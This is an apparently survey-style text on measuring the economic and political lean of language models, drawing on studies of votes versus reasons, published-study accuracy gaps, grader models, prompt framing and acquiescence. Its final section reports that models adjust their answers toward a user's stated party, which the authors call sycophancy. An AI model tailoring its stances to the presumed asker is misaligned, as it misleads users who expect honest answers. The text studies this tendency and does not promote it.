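Economists sometimes divide their profession into "Freshwater" and "Saltwater" schools, named after the Great Lakes and the coasts. Freshwater economists are generally more market-oriented. Gürdal and Torul put economists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution in the Freshwater group, and those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley in the Saltwater group. They then compared votes on the same proposition to measure how much more often a model's vote matched those of economists in each group than those of economists in neither.

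Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched Freshwater economists 3.8 percentage points more often than it matched economists in neither group, and Saltwater economists 1.9 points more often. For GPT-5.2, the two figures were 1.8 and 1.9. The Freshwater figure was higher for 10 of the 15 models, but the differences were small. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.6 and 1.3, and the difference was smaller than either figure's standard error. Gürdal and Torul also report a statistically significant Freshwater effect in 13 models, but this effect is relative to economists in neither group, not Saltwater economists.

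These differences might not be political. Since the models almost never vote "strongly agree," they can hardly ever match an economist who does. If Saltwater economists use that answer more often, the models will match them less, even when both are on the same side. The same mechanism could explain why all 15 models were less likely to match economists who reported high confidence. Gürdal and Torul's explanation is that confident economists tend to hold minority views. Scoring only whether the model and the economist were on the same side would help distinguish between the two explanations.

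For the written reasons, Gürdal and Torul instead compared the models with imitations of three well-known economists: Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley and John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote justifications for all 885 propositions in the manner of each economist. The researchers converted these into positions using the same references, and selected the 346 propositions on which the simulated Acemoglu and the simulated Cochrane were at least two points apart. On these, the reasons of 14 of the 15 models were closer on average to the simulated Acemoglu's, while Grok 4.1's were slightly closer to the simulated Cochrane's. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 were closer to Acemoglu on about 55% of the propositions and to Cochrane on about 30%.

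The paper's abstract places the Freshwater bias in the models' justifications, but in the body the bias is in the votes, and the justifications are closer to the more interventionist economists. The body is the version to rely on because it contains the estimates.

Even so, the results don't establish that votes and reasons lean in opposite directions, because Gürdal and Torul compared the votes with real economists and the reasons with simulated ones. In an appendix, they compare both with real panelists, and the pattern is different. For 8 of the 15 models, the votes correlated most with those of Raj Chetty of Harvard, a Saltwater department. For the reasons, no economist ranked first for more than three models. Chetty alone doesn't represent the Saltwater school, but we would hardly expect this result if the votes were clearly Freshwater.

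A language model's simulation of Cochrane may be a caricature, and the conversion adds errors to the personas' positions as well as to the models'. Conversion errors could also make models look closer to whichever persona is more moderate. Suppose the simulated Cochrane is at 1 on some proposition and the simulated Acemoglu is at 3. An explanation that the conversion can't place will often land near the middle of the scale, and so count as closer to Acemoglu. If the simulated Acemoglu was usually the more moderate, noise alone could make most models look Saltwater. To rule this out, we would need to know how far each persona was from the middle of the scale on the 346 propositions. Across all 885 propositions, the models' average position was almost equally far from all three personas, at 1.10 from Acemoglu, 1.12 from Saez and 1.16 from Cochrane.

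### The comparison that is missing

Gürdal and Torul used one prompt, which always asked for both a vote and reasons. They acknowledge that they could not test how much the wording mattered. We also can't tell from their results whether asking for reasons changed the votes. In Chupilkin's study of international policies, asking for reasons did change DeepSeek's scores.

A controlled experiment would put each proposition to each model in the three formats from the minimum wage example (answer alone, answer first and reasons first) and in a fourth that asks only for reasons. Comparing reasons written alone with reasons written after a vote would show how far a model adapts its explanation to a vote it has already given. With 885 propositions and 15 models, the experiment needs 53,100 answers per wording, fewer than the 64,000 that Chupilkin collected from GPT-4o mini alone. It would therefore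 be practical to test several wordings and sample each several times at an ordinary temperature.

The conversion needs a control too. People, or a model outside the test, could write explanations meant to express each of the five positions, and the researchers could see where the conversion puts them. Suppose the conversion put 35% of the weight on "strongly agree" for explanations written to express "agree." The models voted "agree" 60% of the time, so those votes alone would put 21% of the total weight on "strongly agree," nearly all of the 22.3% that Gürdal and Torul found. If the figure were 5%, the same votes would account for only 3%, and hidden conviction would be a much better explanation.

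The political comparison should use the same economists for votes and reasons, preferably real people. If, on the same propositions and by the same measure, a model's votes still matched those of Chicago economists more often while its reasons matched those of Harvard economists, that would be a surprising finding about the model.

### Looking for recurring arguments

Researchers can also look for the arguments that models repeat, without using a scale. In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) did this with the Political Compass Test. They gave its propositions to six open models, now several generations old, using 420 prompts that combined 20 instructions with 21 personas, such as a far-left or an upper-class person. About 70,000 of the 156,240 answers were free text.

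A Mistral model first sorted the free-text answers by whether they supported or opposed the proposition. It agreed with human labels 87% of the time on a test set. Wright and colleagues then split the answers into sentences, computed an embedding for each one and grouped very similar sentences. They discarded groups of fewer than ten sentences and a few very large ones, which removed 95% of the 570,000 sentences. The sentence closest to the center of each remaining group became its summary, and a language model filtered out groups with no real argument, such as variations on "I agree with the proposition." This left 584 recurring arguments, which they call tropes. One of them is "Companies should provide fair wages, safe conditions, and support for communities."

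Most of the tropes appeared in the answers of at least two models. In the propositions about social values, 32 tropes appeared under far-left, far-right and mainstream personas alike, although these personas often gave very different multiple-choice answers. Wright and colleagues conclude that comparing only stances can hide similarities in the arguments.

However, this comparison records only whether a trope appears, not how often. One trope about recognizing love regardless of gender counts as shared by Llama 2 and Llama 3, although it appeared 6 times in Llama 2's answers and 59 times in Llama 3's. Frequency matters more for measuring political lean. If two models both mention job losses when they discuss the minimum wage, but one does so in 5% of its answers and the other in 80%, their users will come away with different impressions.

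The method is also better at detecting stock phrases than arguments in general. The 584 tropes cover 20,597 sentences, less than 4% of the total, so the method can miss an argument that a model words differently each time. Wright and colleagues caution that the grouping is sensitive to its settings and hard to evaluate.

Unlike with a similarity rating, readers can check the results by reading the sentences in each group. Sorting the answers by stance beforehand also partly protects against embeddings' trouble with negation. "It would cost few jobs" will mostly appear in support of a higher minimum wage and "it would cost many jobs" in opposition, so the two rarely end up in the same group. To turn the list of arguments into a position on the economic axis, somebody still has to decide whether a warning about prices is market-oriented and how much weight to give it relative to a remark about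 fairness.

### Human coders and grader models

People can make these decisions by reading the explanations with a codebook, a set of written rules for classifying text. For the minimum wage, they might record whether an explanation predicts job losses, whether it appeals to fairness and which side it supports overall. If two coders work independently, Cohen's kappa can measure their agreement. Coding by hand is slow, however. The 15 models in Gürdal and Torul's study produced 13,275 explanations, which would take one coder about 220 hours at one minute each.

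Most researchers therefore have a grader model classify all the answers and ask people to check a sample. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored every answer under the same instructions. Their scores correlated at 0.74 with a human coder's on 700 classifications. The main results on refusals and on whether the assistants adapted their stances to the user's politics held with either grader alone. This makes it less likely that one grader's quirks produced them, although two models can share a bias.

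The agreement was weaker in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). Three grader models and three volunteers from the researchers' lab rated 100 answers from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right), and the graders' average ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the volunteers'. This probably understates the usual agreement, because the researchers chose the answers from the condition in which the graders disagreed with each other most. At that correlation, the graders' ratings account for about 40% of the variation in the volunteers' ratings. That may be enough to compare averages over thousands of answers, provided the errors don't favor one side, but not to classify a single answer with confidence.

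Grader models were more accurate than similarity ratings in Vera Pichardo's test, but they matched the real distribution of ratings less closely in Maier and colleagues' study. When GPT-4o rated its own comments as a shopper, the distribution of its ratings had a similarity of 0.72 to the real one, compared with 0.88 for the similarity method. A method can rate individual texts accurately and still get the overall spread wrong, or the reverse. Measuring how often models argue forcefully depends on getting the spread right.

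Vera Pichardo also objects that a model rating its own text is like a student grading their own exam. In a further experiment, when a Claude model rated Claude's text, its errors varied about a quarter as much as those of the similarity ratings. GPT-4o's ratings of the same text were almost as uniform, so a model's familiarity with its own writing does not seem to be the cause. Vera Pichardo sees this uniformity as artificial, but we would also expect a better rater to make smaller errors.

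Some explanations are hard to score, however good the grader is. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) looked at cases in which a model's political stance seemed to change with the prompting method, and found that grader errors explained only a small share of them. More often, the model had expressed its stance weakly, by saying there was too little context, avoiding taking a side or discussing a secondary issue. An example would be "The effect of a $15 minimum wage depends on local living costs." A grader using a five-point scale must still score this explanation, most likely as "uncertain," which is also the score for a considered judgment that the evidence is balanced.

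*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* avoids some of this by having the graders classify each answer before scoring it. They record whether the assistant gave a view as its own, declined to give one, or presented one side as simply correct. The last category would include an explanation such as "a higher minimum wage reduces poverty," which a model might state as fact.

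## Questions that have an empirical answer

A model's answer in favor of a $15 minimum wage combines a forecast of the effects with a judgment about which effects matter. Researchers can test the forecast separately by asking about effects economists have already measured. For example, they can describe a published study of a minimum wage increase and ask whether employment rose, fell or stayed about the same. Because these questions have correct answers, researchers can check whether a model's errors mostly favor one side, whereas an opinion test shows only which side its answers favor.

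We can infer little about the political slant of a model's errors from how often it makes them. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) examined what models invent when they answer questions about news articles. The article's political slant only slightly affected how often the models invented something, but the inventions leaned left even when the article leaned right. A vendor could therefore halve the number of errors without changing their slant.

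### A test built from published studies

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from working papers of the US National Bureau of Economic Research that later appeared in five leading economics journals or three leading finance journals. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to list each paper's claims about cause and effect, such as the effect of a subsidy on how many people buy insurance. They ran it three times on each paper, kept the claims that appeared at least twice, and used three other models to filter out the weak ones. This left 10,490 pairs of a treatment (the cause) and an outcome, from 2,595 papers. Three economics professors, two of whom co-wrote the paper, checked a sample and approved 87% of the pairs in it that had passed the filter.

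Each question describes a study's setting in a short paragraph and names the treatment and the outcome. In one question, the treatment is a minimum wage increase from $4.25 to $5.05 during a regional recession. The model must predict whether the study found a significant increase in the outcome (+), a significant decrease (−), no significant effect ("none") or different effects for different groups or methods ("mixed"). The correct answer is the result that the study's authors preferred. A model that answers correctly has therefore predicted one study's finding, which may not hold for minimum wages in general.

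These predictions are difficult. Three economists who answered ten single-study questions each were right half the time, less often than the models on the same questions. On the economics questions, 19 models averaged 80% accuracy when the study had found an increase, 66% when it had found a decrease and only 18% when it had found no significant effect.

The models seem to rely mostly on general expectations about what a policy does. When Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting and allowed "unknown" as an answer, GPT-4o gave that answer to fewer than one question in ten. In another test, adding the description raised the models' average accuracy only from 68% to 74%. If a model has absorbed one side's view of how the economy works, it would show in those general expectations.

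### Effects on which the two sides disagree

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, searched the same 10,490 pairs for those where market-oriented and intervention-oriented people would expect different effects. They had four models, from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families, predict what each side would expect. They told the models to ignore whether either side would like the policy, and warned them that most pairs are not contested. The effect of corporate taxes on business investment was an example of a contested pair, and the effect of an oil price shock on inflation was an uncontested one.

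A pair counted as contested if at least three of the four models gave the two sides different signs, and the majority sign for one side also differed from the majority sign for the other. This left 1,056 pairs, about a tenth of the total. For 878 of them, the published result matched one side's expectation. The intervention side was right in 507 cases (57.7%) and the market side in 371 (42.3%). In the other 178, neither side was right. This happens, for example, when one side expects an increase, the other expects a decrease, and the study finds no effect.

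An earlier version of the paper counted only 751 usable pairs and reported slightly larger differences between the two sides, so both sets of figures are in circulation.

### The accuracy gap and the directional error score

The simpler of the two measures is the accuracy gap:

Accuracy gap = accuracy on intervention-side results − accuracy on market-side results

The other measure looks only at the wrong answers. Let *E*_int be the number of errors in which the model gave the sign that the intervention side expects, *E*_mkt the number in which it gave the sign that the market side expects, and *E*_total the number of all errors, including wrong answers of "none" or "mixed" that match neither side. Then

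Directional error score = (*E*_int − *E*_mkt) / *E*_total

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with intervention-side results and 100 with market-side results. It gets 80 of the first group right and 70 of the second, so its accuracy gap is +10 percentage points. Of its 20 errors in the first group, 12 have the market side's sign, and of its 30 errors in the second, 22 have the intervention side's sign. Its directional error score is (22 − 12) / 50, or +20%.

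The test has 507 intervention-side results and only 371 market-side ones, so a model has more chances to err toward the market. If the groups were equal in size, a model that treats both sides alike would score zero on both measures. With the actual groups, a model that is right 70% of the time on both sides, and gives the opposite side's sign in half of its errors, has a directional error score of about −8%. A directional error score of zero therefore indicates a slight tilt toward intervention.

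### What 20 models got wrong

Lee and colleagues tested 20 models, and 17 were more accurate when the published result favored the intervention side. The average gap was 8.5 points for the 13 closed models, whose vendors keep the trained model private, and 14.2 points for the seven open ones. The table shows nine of the 20.

| Model | Accuracy, intervention-side results (%) | Accuracy, market-side results (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Directional error score (%) |
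|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.5 | 55.3 | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5 | 58.2 | +17.3 | +12.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.5 | 48.2 | +17.2 | +6.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 81.1 | 64.4 | +16.6 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4 | 64.2 | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1 | 75.5 | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6 | 83.0 | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6 | 69.5 | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 71.7 | −3.3 | −10.2 |

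The last three models leaned slightly the other way, but with this many questions, chance alone could easily produce a 3-point gap. Gemini 3 Flash's directional error score of −7.3% is also about what an even-handed model would get. "Balanced" describes these models more accurately than "market-oriented".

They may have been balanced because they recognized the studies and so didn't have to fall back on their expectations. For *EconCausal*, Lee and colleagues asked models to name the paper behind a question. Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct title, journal and at least one author 59% of the time, Opus 4.6 26% and Sonnet 4.6 22%. No other model that took both tests got above 15%. However, models were not reliably more accurate on the questions whose papers they could name, so the more capable models may just be better at both tasks.

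The gap also varied by topic. It was large in healthcare and almost absent in trade, but only 38 contested pairs concerned trade, too few for a precise estimate. In the earlier version of the study, the gap was about 21 points in healthcare and 18 in welfare and redistribution, while taxation leaned very slightly toward the market.

Models were less accurate on contested pairs than on the rest, and the closed models' accuracy fell from 74.5% to 60.8%. Much of this drop comes from the 178 pairs where the study's finding contradicted both sides. Judging from their averages, the closed models were right on about 21% of these pairs, compared with about 69% of the contested pairs where one side was right.

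### Difficulty, wording and training

Lee and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because market-side results are harder to predict. They had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of each pair from 1 to 5, then compared equal numbers of intervention-side and market-side pairs with the same topic and rating. In the earlier version, matching the pairs this way reduced the average gap only from 11.5 to 10.6 points.

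Another regression, on all 878 pairs, adjusted for the model, topic, difficulty and sign of the result. The sign matters because models are better at predicting increases, and the intervention side may expect increases more often. Adjusting for the sign shrank the estimated advantage by only about a tenth. After all the adjustments, the odds of a correct answer were still 1.5 times as high for intervention-side results, enough to raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 69%.

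GPT-5 mini is not an ideal rater of difficulty, because its own accuracy gap was 9.7 points and the prompt gave it the correct sign. But if market-side results ran against its predictions, it would have rated them as harder than they were. The matching would then have paired them with harder intervention-side results, making the gap look smaller than it is.

Changing the prompt made little difference. Lee and colleagues tried five variants on 16 of the models, including a shorter prompt and several that changed the order of the options. Across the original prompt and the variants, the average gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 12.9 and 14.6 for open ones.

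However, none of the variants compared answers with and without reasons. The main prompt asked first for the sign and then for "a concise explanation," so the results don't show whether reasoning before the answer would narrow the gap. In the *EconCausal* experiments, giving GPT-5 models a little more private reasoning improved their accuracy on some tasks, but further reasoning brought no consistent gains. Those experiments did not separate the two sides.

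In another test, the prompt included one solved question from a related paper. An example with a market-side result should have led to more market-side answers if examples could steer the models. But when the correct answer was also on the market side, the share of market-side answers was 4.6 points lower with such an example than without one. Lee and colleagues see the failure of such examples as a sign that the tendency is persistent. However, some of the change may come from the different questions, since the figures without an example cover all 878 pairs and those with one cover only the 125 to 158 that had a suitable example. A stricter comparison, which tested three open models on the same 89 questions with and without an example, found no reliable shift in either direction.

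The examples may also have been too loosely related to the questions to affect the answers, because they only had to share subject codes. The *EconCausal* experiments used examples about nearly the same treatment and outcome, and models followed those too readily. When the effect in the example had a different sign from the correct answer, average accuracy was 44%, compared with 56% without the example. A single study can evidently change a model's answer if it is close enough to the question.

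The gap seems to arise partly before post-training. In the earlier version of the study, the base model of Qwen 3 14B had a gap of 16.3 points and the post-trained model 15.7. For Qwen 3 8B, the gap grew from 12.5 to 21.6 points. On the opinion statements that Faulborn and colleagues used, by contrast, base models scored around zero and only post-trained models leaned left. Two models from one family are a small sample, but a tendency in the base model must come from the text it learned to predict.

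### Guessing in the right proportions

When the models gave a sign that one of the two sides expected, they gave the intervention side's 59.5% of the time, close to the true share of 57.7%. This makes the accuracy gap harder to interpret, because a model that simply guessed in the right proportions would also have one.

Suppose that every wrong answer has the other side's sign. For a model's answers to split between the two sides in the same proportion as the results, it must make equally many errors in each direction, say 150. Those errors are 30% of the 507 intervention-side results and 40% of the 371 market-side ones, so the model is right on 70% of the intervention-side results and 60% of the market-side ones. The 20 models actually averaged 70.3% and 59.8%. The gap due to the unequal numbers of results is smaller if some wrong answers are "none" or "mixed," but it is still about 7 points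 if half of them are.

So most of the average gap could come from models predicting intervention-side results about as often as these journals report them. Matching the pairs by difficulty does not rule this out, because the models answered each question separately and removing some questions afterward cannot change their answers to the rest.

Psychologists find the same pattern in people. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, participants judged whether news headlines were true. They were more willing to call a headline true when it suited their politics, but no better at telling true from false. As a result, among headlines that suited them, they were more accurate on the true ones and less accurate on the false ones. Unequal accuracy can therefore come from a general readiness to give one kind of answer, without any difference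 in ability.

Relying on a correct average is sensible when the details of a case don't settle it, but users whose questions have market-side answers will get more wrong answers as a result. Some models also lean toward intervention-side answers well beyond what the average supports. Qwen 3 8B made about 166 errors on the 371 market-side results and about 124 on the 507 intervention-side ones, a difference that guessing in the right proportions would not produce.

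### Who labeled the sides, and which studies got published

The labels for what each side would expect came from language models, some of which belong to the same families as the models tested. If those labels misrepresented what market-oriented economists believe, both measures would be inaccurate. Lee and colleagues had two economics professors review 126 of the pairs, and the reviews confirmed the labels in 94% and 98% of cases.

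This suggests the labels are plausible, but the papers' titles could still have biased them. The labeling models were given each paper's title, though not its result, and a title can hint at the finding or a model might recall the paper. If that influenced a model's label for what the intervention side would expect, that side would appear right more often than it should.

Another objection is that the published results may be a skewed sample. Lee and colleagues reply that they chose leading journals because their findings have passed unusually strict review. They concede that careful studies can still be unrepresentative as a group, since economists choose which questions to study and journals choose which results to publish. They also accept that ideological preference may not be the only cause of the pattern, but argue that a one-sided error matters for policy analysis whatever its cause.

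Researchers' politics could add to the skew, though the evidence is disputed. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) examined an experiment in which 71 teams used the same data to answer the same question about immigration, and reported that the researchers' policy views influenced their findings. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Auspurg and Brüderl) reanalyzed the data and found that the association depended on a coding error, which had effectively excluded 80 contrary results from four teams.

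*Truth and Bias, Left and Right* points out that many studies of whether liberal or conservative people are better at spotting false news use items selected in advance. The choice of items can favor one side, just as the choice of studies can here.

### When an accurate answer looks partisan

If we take the published results as correct, a model that answered all 878 questions correctly would give the intervention side's answer 57.7% of the time. Anyone who defined neutrality as an even split would conclude that the model leaned toward intervention. The model would have to get at least 68 questions wrong to split its answers evenly between the two sides. With a different selection of studies, the same model could look market-oriented.

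Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found a related tension between truthfulness and political neutrality in training. They trained small reward models to score true statements higher than false ones. Reward models score answers during post-training so that the main model learns to produce the higher-scoring ones. The training data were four sets of everyday, scientific and other facts, from which the researchers had removed the little political content they found. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of 12 combinations of training data and model size, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average, but on taxes the right-leaning ones scored higher.

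Fulay and colleagues could not identify the cause. Differences in style explained the pattern in only one of the four sets. The result does not show that left-leaning statements are truer, since many of them express values. The reward models may also have learned some other feature that true statements share. Still, the experiment suggests that a vendor who trains only for accuracy might shift a model's politics unintentionally.

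Tests based on published studies can detect factual errors that an opinion test misses. Suppose two models both agree that the government should raise the minimum wage. One correctly predicts the results of employment studies, whether or not they found job losses, while the other is repeatedly wrong about the studies that did. An opinion test gives both models the same score, but questions about the studies show that the second model's support may rest partly on a factual mistake.

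The first model's answers could still favor one side. Answers from two equally accurate models can give different weight to the same job losses, so one model's answers could support the increase and the other's oppose it, even though both models would have an accuracy gap of zero.

A model can also get the sign of an effect right and its size wrong. The correct answer is the same for a study that finds a 0.5% fall in employment and one that finds a 10% fall, so a model could get both right and still tell users that any minimum wage increase is a disaster for low-paid workers, or that the losses are always trivial.

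## Separating the model's lean from the wording of the prompt

A model that agrees with raising the minimum wage may agree just as readily with leaving it unchanged. Or it may support the raise only when the user sounds liberal, or when the question calls the current minimum a "poverty wage." Researchers therefore ask about the same policy in several ways and compare the results to find out how much of an answer comes from the model's lean.

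### Reversed statements

Suppose a model rates "The government should raise the minimum wage" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). In a new conversation, it rates "The government should not raise the minimum wage." Let *L* be its lean toward intervention on this question and *A* its acquiescence:

Agreement with the statement = 3 + *L* + *A*

Agreement with its opposite = 3 − *L* + *A*

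If the ratings are 4 and 3, adding the two equations gives *A* = 0.5 and subtracting them gives *L* = 0.5. A researcher who asked only about the first statement would have measured a lean of one point from the midpoint, twice the model's actual lean. One pair covers only one policy, so the overall lean is the average of *L* over many pairs.

A list with equal numbers of statements for each side also cancels out acquiescence on average. In the Political Compass Test, however, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*) counted 36 propositions for which agreeing is right-wing and 20 for which it is left-wing, so a model that agreed with everything would score to the right of center. Nearly all the imbalance is on the social axis, where the split is 25 to 10. The remaining propositions, which include the economic ones, split 11 to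 10, so acquiescence should have little effect on the economic score.

The arithmetic works only if the reversed statement is the opposite of the original. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, a study mostly about geopolitics, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) paired a question about whether Palestinians are entitled to their land with the same question about Israelis. A model can answer yes to both without contradicting itself, so two yeses don't prove acquiescence.

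Models can also misread a negation. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, now several generations old, on statements from European voting advice questionnaires. It compared answers to each statement with answers to its negation using Cohen's kappa, on which a perfectly consistent respondent would score −1. Human volunteers averaged −0.69, and no model came closer to −1 than −0.36. Newer models probably handle "not" better, but *A* can still include misunderstanding as well as agreeableness.

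### A term for each influence

Acquiescence is one of many effects of prompt framing, which covers any wording, assumption or user detail that can move the answer while the policy question stays the same. A more general equation has a term for each influence:

Score = *μ* + *M* + *T* + *F* + *MF* + *ε*

Answers that favor more intervention get higher scores. *μ* is the average over all models, topics and framings. *M* is how far a model's average is from *μ*, *T* is the effect of the topic, and *F* is the general effect of the framing across models. *MF*, the model-by-framing interaction, is how much more or less one model reacts to a framing than the others do. *ε* is everything else, including chance.

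Here is an invented example with two models and two wordings of the same questions:

| | Intervention-friendly wording | Market-friendly wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Model Y | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Both models lean half a point toward intervention, so *M* is zero for each. The wording moves the average score by 0.55 points in either direction (*F*), and it moves Model Y's score by 0.45 points more than that and Model X's by 0.45 less (*MF*). A researcher who used only the first wording would conclude that Model Y favors intervention far more than Model X does, and one who used only the second would conclude the reverse.

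"Bias" should refer to *μ* + *M*, measured from the midpoint or another standard of neutrality the researcher has chosen. *M* alone would miss a lean that all the models share, because that lean is included in *μ*. The framing effect *F* isn't a bias of any particular model. A large *MF* means that a model is unusually easy to sway, which is a separate fault. It becomes a political fault if the model adapts more readily to one side's wording than to the other's.

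Even *μ* + *M* depends on which framings the researcher included, so a study needs enough of them. Let *σ*²_M be the variance of the models' true averages, *σ*²_MF the variance of the interaction and *n* the number of framings. If each model answers enough questions for the other noise to be negligible, the share of the measured differences between models that reflects real differences in their averages is

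*σ*²_M / (*σ*²_M + *σ*²_MF / *n*)

If differences in lean between models have a variance of 0.1 and differences in prompt wording add a variance of 0.3, lean accounts for 25% of the variance in scores from a single framing and 80% in scores averaged over twelve framings. Running the same prompt more times would not raise this share.

Framing can matter far more than the choice of model. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) attributes 88% of the variation in economic scores to the framing, less than 3% to the model and 8% to the interaction between the two. However, these percentages depend on how strong the framings are, and the framings here were system prompts, some of them ideologically extreme. If a researcher tells every model to argue like a socialist and then like a libertarian, framing will explain nearly all of the variation.

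The language of a prompt and irrelevant text within it can also shift a model's measured stance. *Clash of Languages* (2026) varied the language of requests to write about 14 topics. On every topic, the political midpoint of the writing varied more between languages than between models, typically by a factor of 3.4. In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, D'Avenia and Basile (2025) put encyclopedia paragraphs about objects such as chairs and sinks before the Political Compass propositions, and found that even these could shift the scores consistently. One answer began an argument about economic systems with "Just as a sink is designed to serve a purpose." The main results came from a small model modified not to refuse, so they are weak evidence about current products. But the statistical design is useful because it separated the effect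 of the added paragraph from the effects of the ten question templates.

### Loaded terms and loaded premises

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced POLI-SHIFT, a dataset for measuring framing effects on ordinary political questions. It covers ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three closed ones: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

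One treatment swapped contested terms. For example, a statement about British military aid mentioned either "Russia's unprovoked invasion" or "Russia's special military operation." Another treatment used premises that favor one side, and a third described the user in a short biography. In the first two treatments, the models answered each prompt five times on a five-point scale and five times in free text of up to 50 words. Three grader models placed the free-text answers on the same scale.

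The table shows the average difference in stance between the two sides' versions, in points on the five-point scale.

| Treatment | Multiple choice | Free text | Both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested terms | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Premises | 0.73 | 1.55 | 1.14 |

Changing only the contested terms reversed the side that a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. The closed models differed widely in multiple choice, where GPT-6 Luna reversed on 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini did so on at most 0.9%. Chance explains few of these reversals, since free-text answers almost never reversed in the direction opposite to the wording. The exact rate in free text depends on the graders. For open-weight models, it was 9.8% using the median of the three grades, and between 7.8% and 20.5% using one grader at a time.

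None of the ten topics is directly about taxes, wages or trade. The closest are healthcare and public services, where contested terms moved the stance by 0.83 points, climate policy (0.80) and Brexit (0.54). Together they average about 0.72, close to the overall figure. The effect on immigration, which is partly an economic issue, was only 0.28. These results suggest that loaded terms matter for economic policy, but they don't measure how much such terms would move an answer about taxes. A direct test could use "estate tax" in one version of a question and "death tax," its opponents' name for it, in the other.

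Contested terms change more than a prompt's wording, because a word like "unprovoked" is also a claim about how the war began. The premise treatment is even less a test of wording. For immigration, one multiple-choice statement was that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and another was that immigration lowers wages and takes Americans' jobs. These are different claims, and a person could believe both.

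The reversed-statement arithmetic shows what the multiple-choice figure measures. The open-weight models' average agreement was 4.29 with one side's statements and 2.47 with the other's. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues flipped the second rating to 6 − 2.47 = 3.53, so that both had the same political direction, and subtracted it from the first, which gives 0.76. In symbols, this is

(3 + *L* + *A*) − [6 − (3 − *L* + *A*)] = 2*A*

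The lean cancels out, and the premise effect is twice the acquiescence term *A*. This term may not reflect blind agreement, since a model might agree with two compatible claims on their merits. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore interpret the figure as a difference in agreement, not as a change in policy stance.

The free-text questions also make it hard to separate a model's policy views from how it handles a question's premise. When a user asks, "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?", a model that answers without challenging the premise will describe lower wages and lost jobs. A grader will probably score the answer as opposed to immigration, although the model may have given no view on immigration policy. A model that challenges the premise would score closer to the middle. The large effect of premises in free text is a reason to worry about how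 models handle leading questions, but it doesn't show that their policy preferences changed.

### Who seems to be asking

Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same 500 questions and changed only who the asker claimed to be. The questions came from Pew Research Center surveys and were ones on which Democrats and Republicans differ. In one condition, the prompt began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In another, the asker was a progressive Democrat. For 30 of the most partisan questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

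| Stated identity | Answers closer to Democrats' than Republicans' (%, range across models) | Asker wants the Democratic answer, according to the models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77 | 75 |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93 | 87 |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43 | 19 |

The conservative introduction lowered the share of answers closer to Democrats' by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. On a measure of distance from each party's answers, it moved the models about eight times as far as the progressive introduction did. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the person behind the plain prompt, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. They conclude that the left lean in standard tests is partly sycophancy, with the models telling a presumed left-leaning researcher what that person seems to want to hear.

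The models' guesses about the asker are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that treats the Democratic answer as correct might also predict that anyone asking wants to hear it. Törnberg and Schimmel also introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student and a retiree filling in a mailed survey. If the left lean came mainly from tailoring answers to a presumed academic, these introductions should have reduced it considerably. On the distance measure, the ordinary American and retiree introductions moved the answers right by about 0.03 and the student introduction hardly moved them, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. Most of the lean therefore remained when the asker had no stated politics.

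Törnberg and Schimmel found that the models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They interpret this as the models adapting to their audience. However, with only six models, this correlation does not reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. It could also arise simply because a model that starts further left has more room to move right. Some models may have treated the introduction as an instruction to answer like a conservative, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed.

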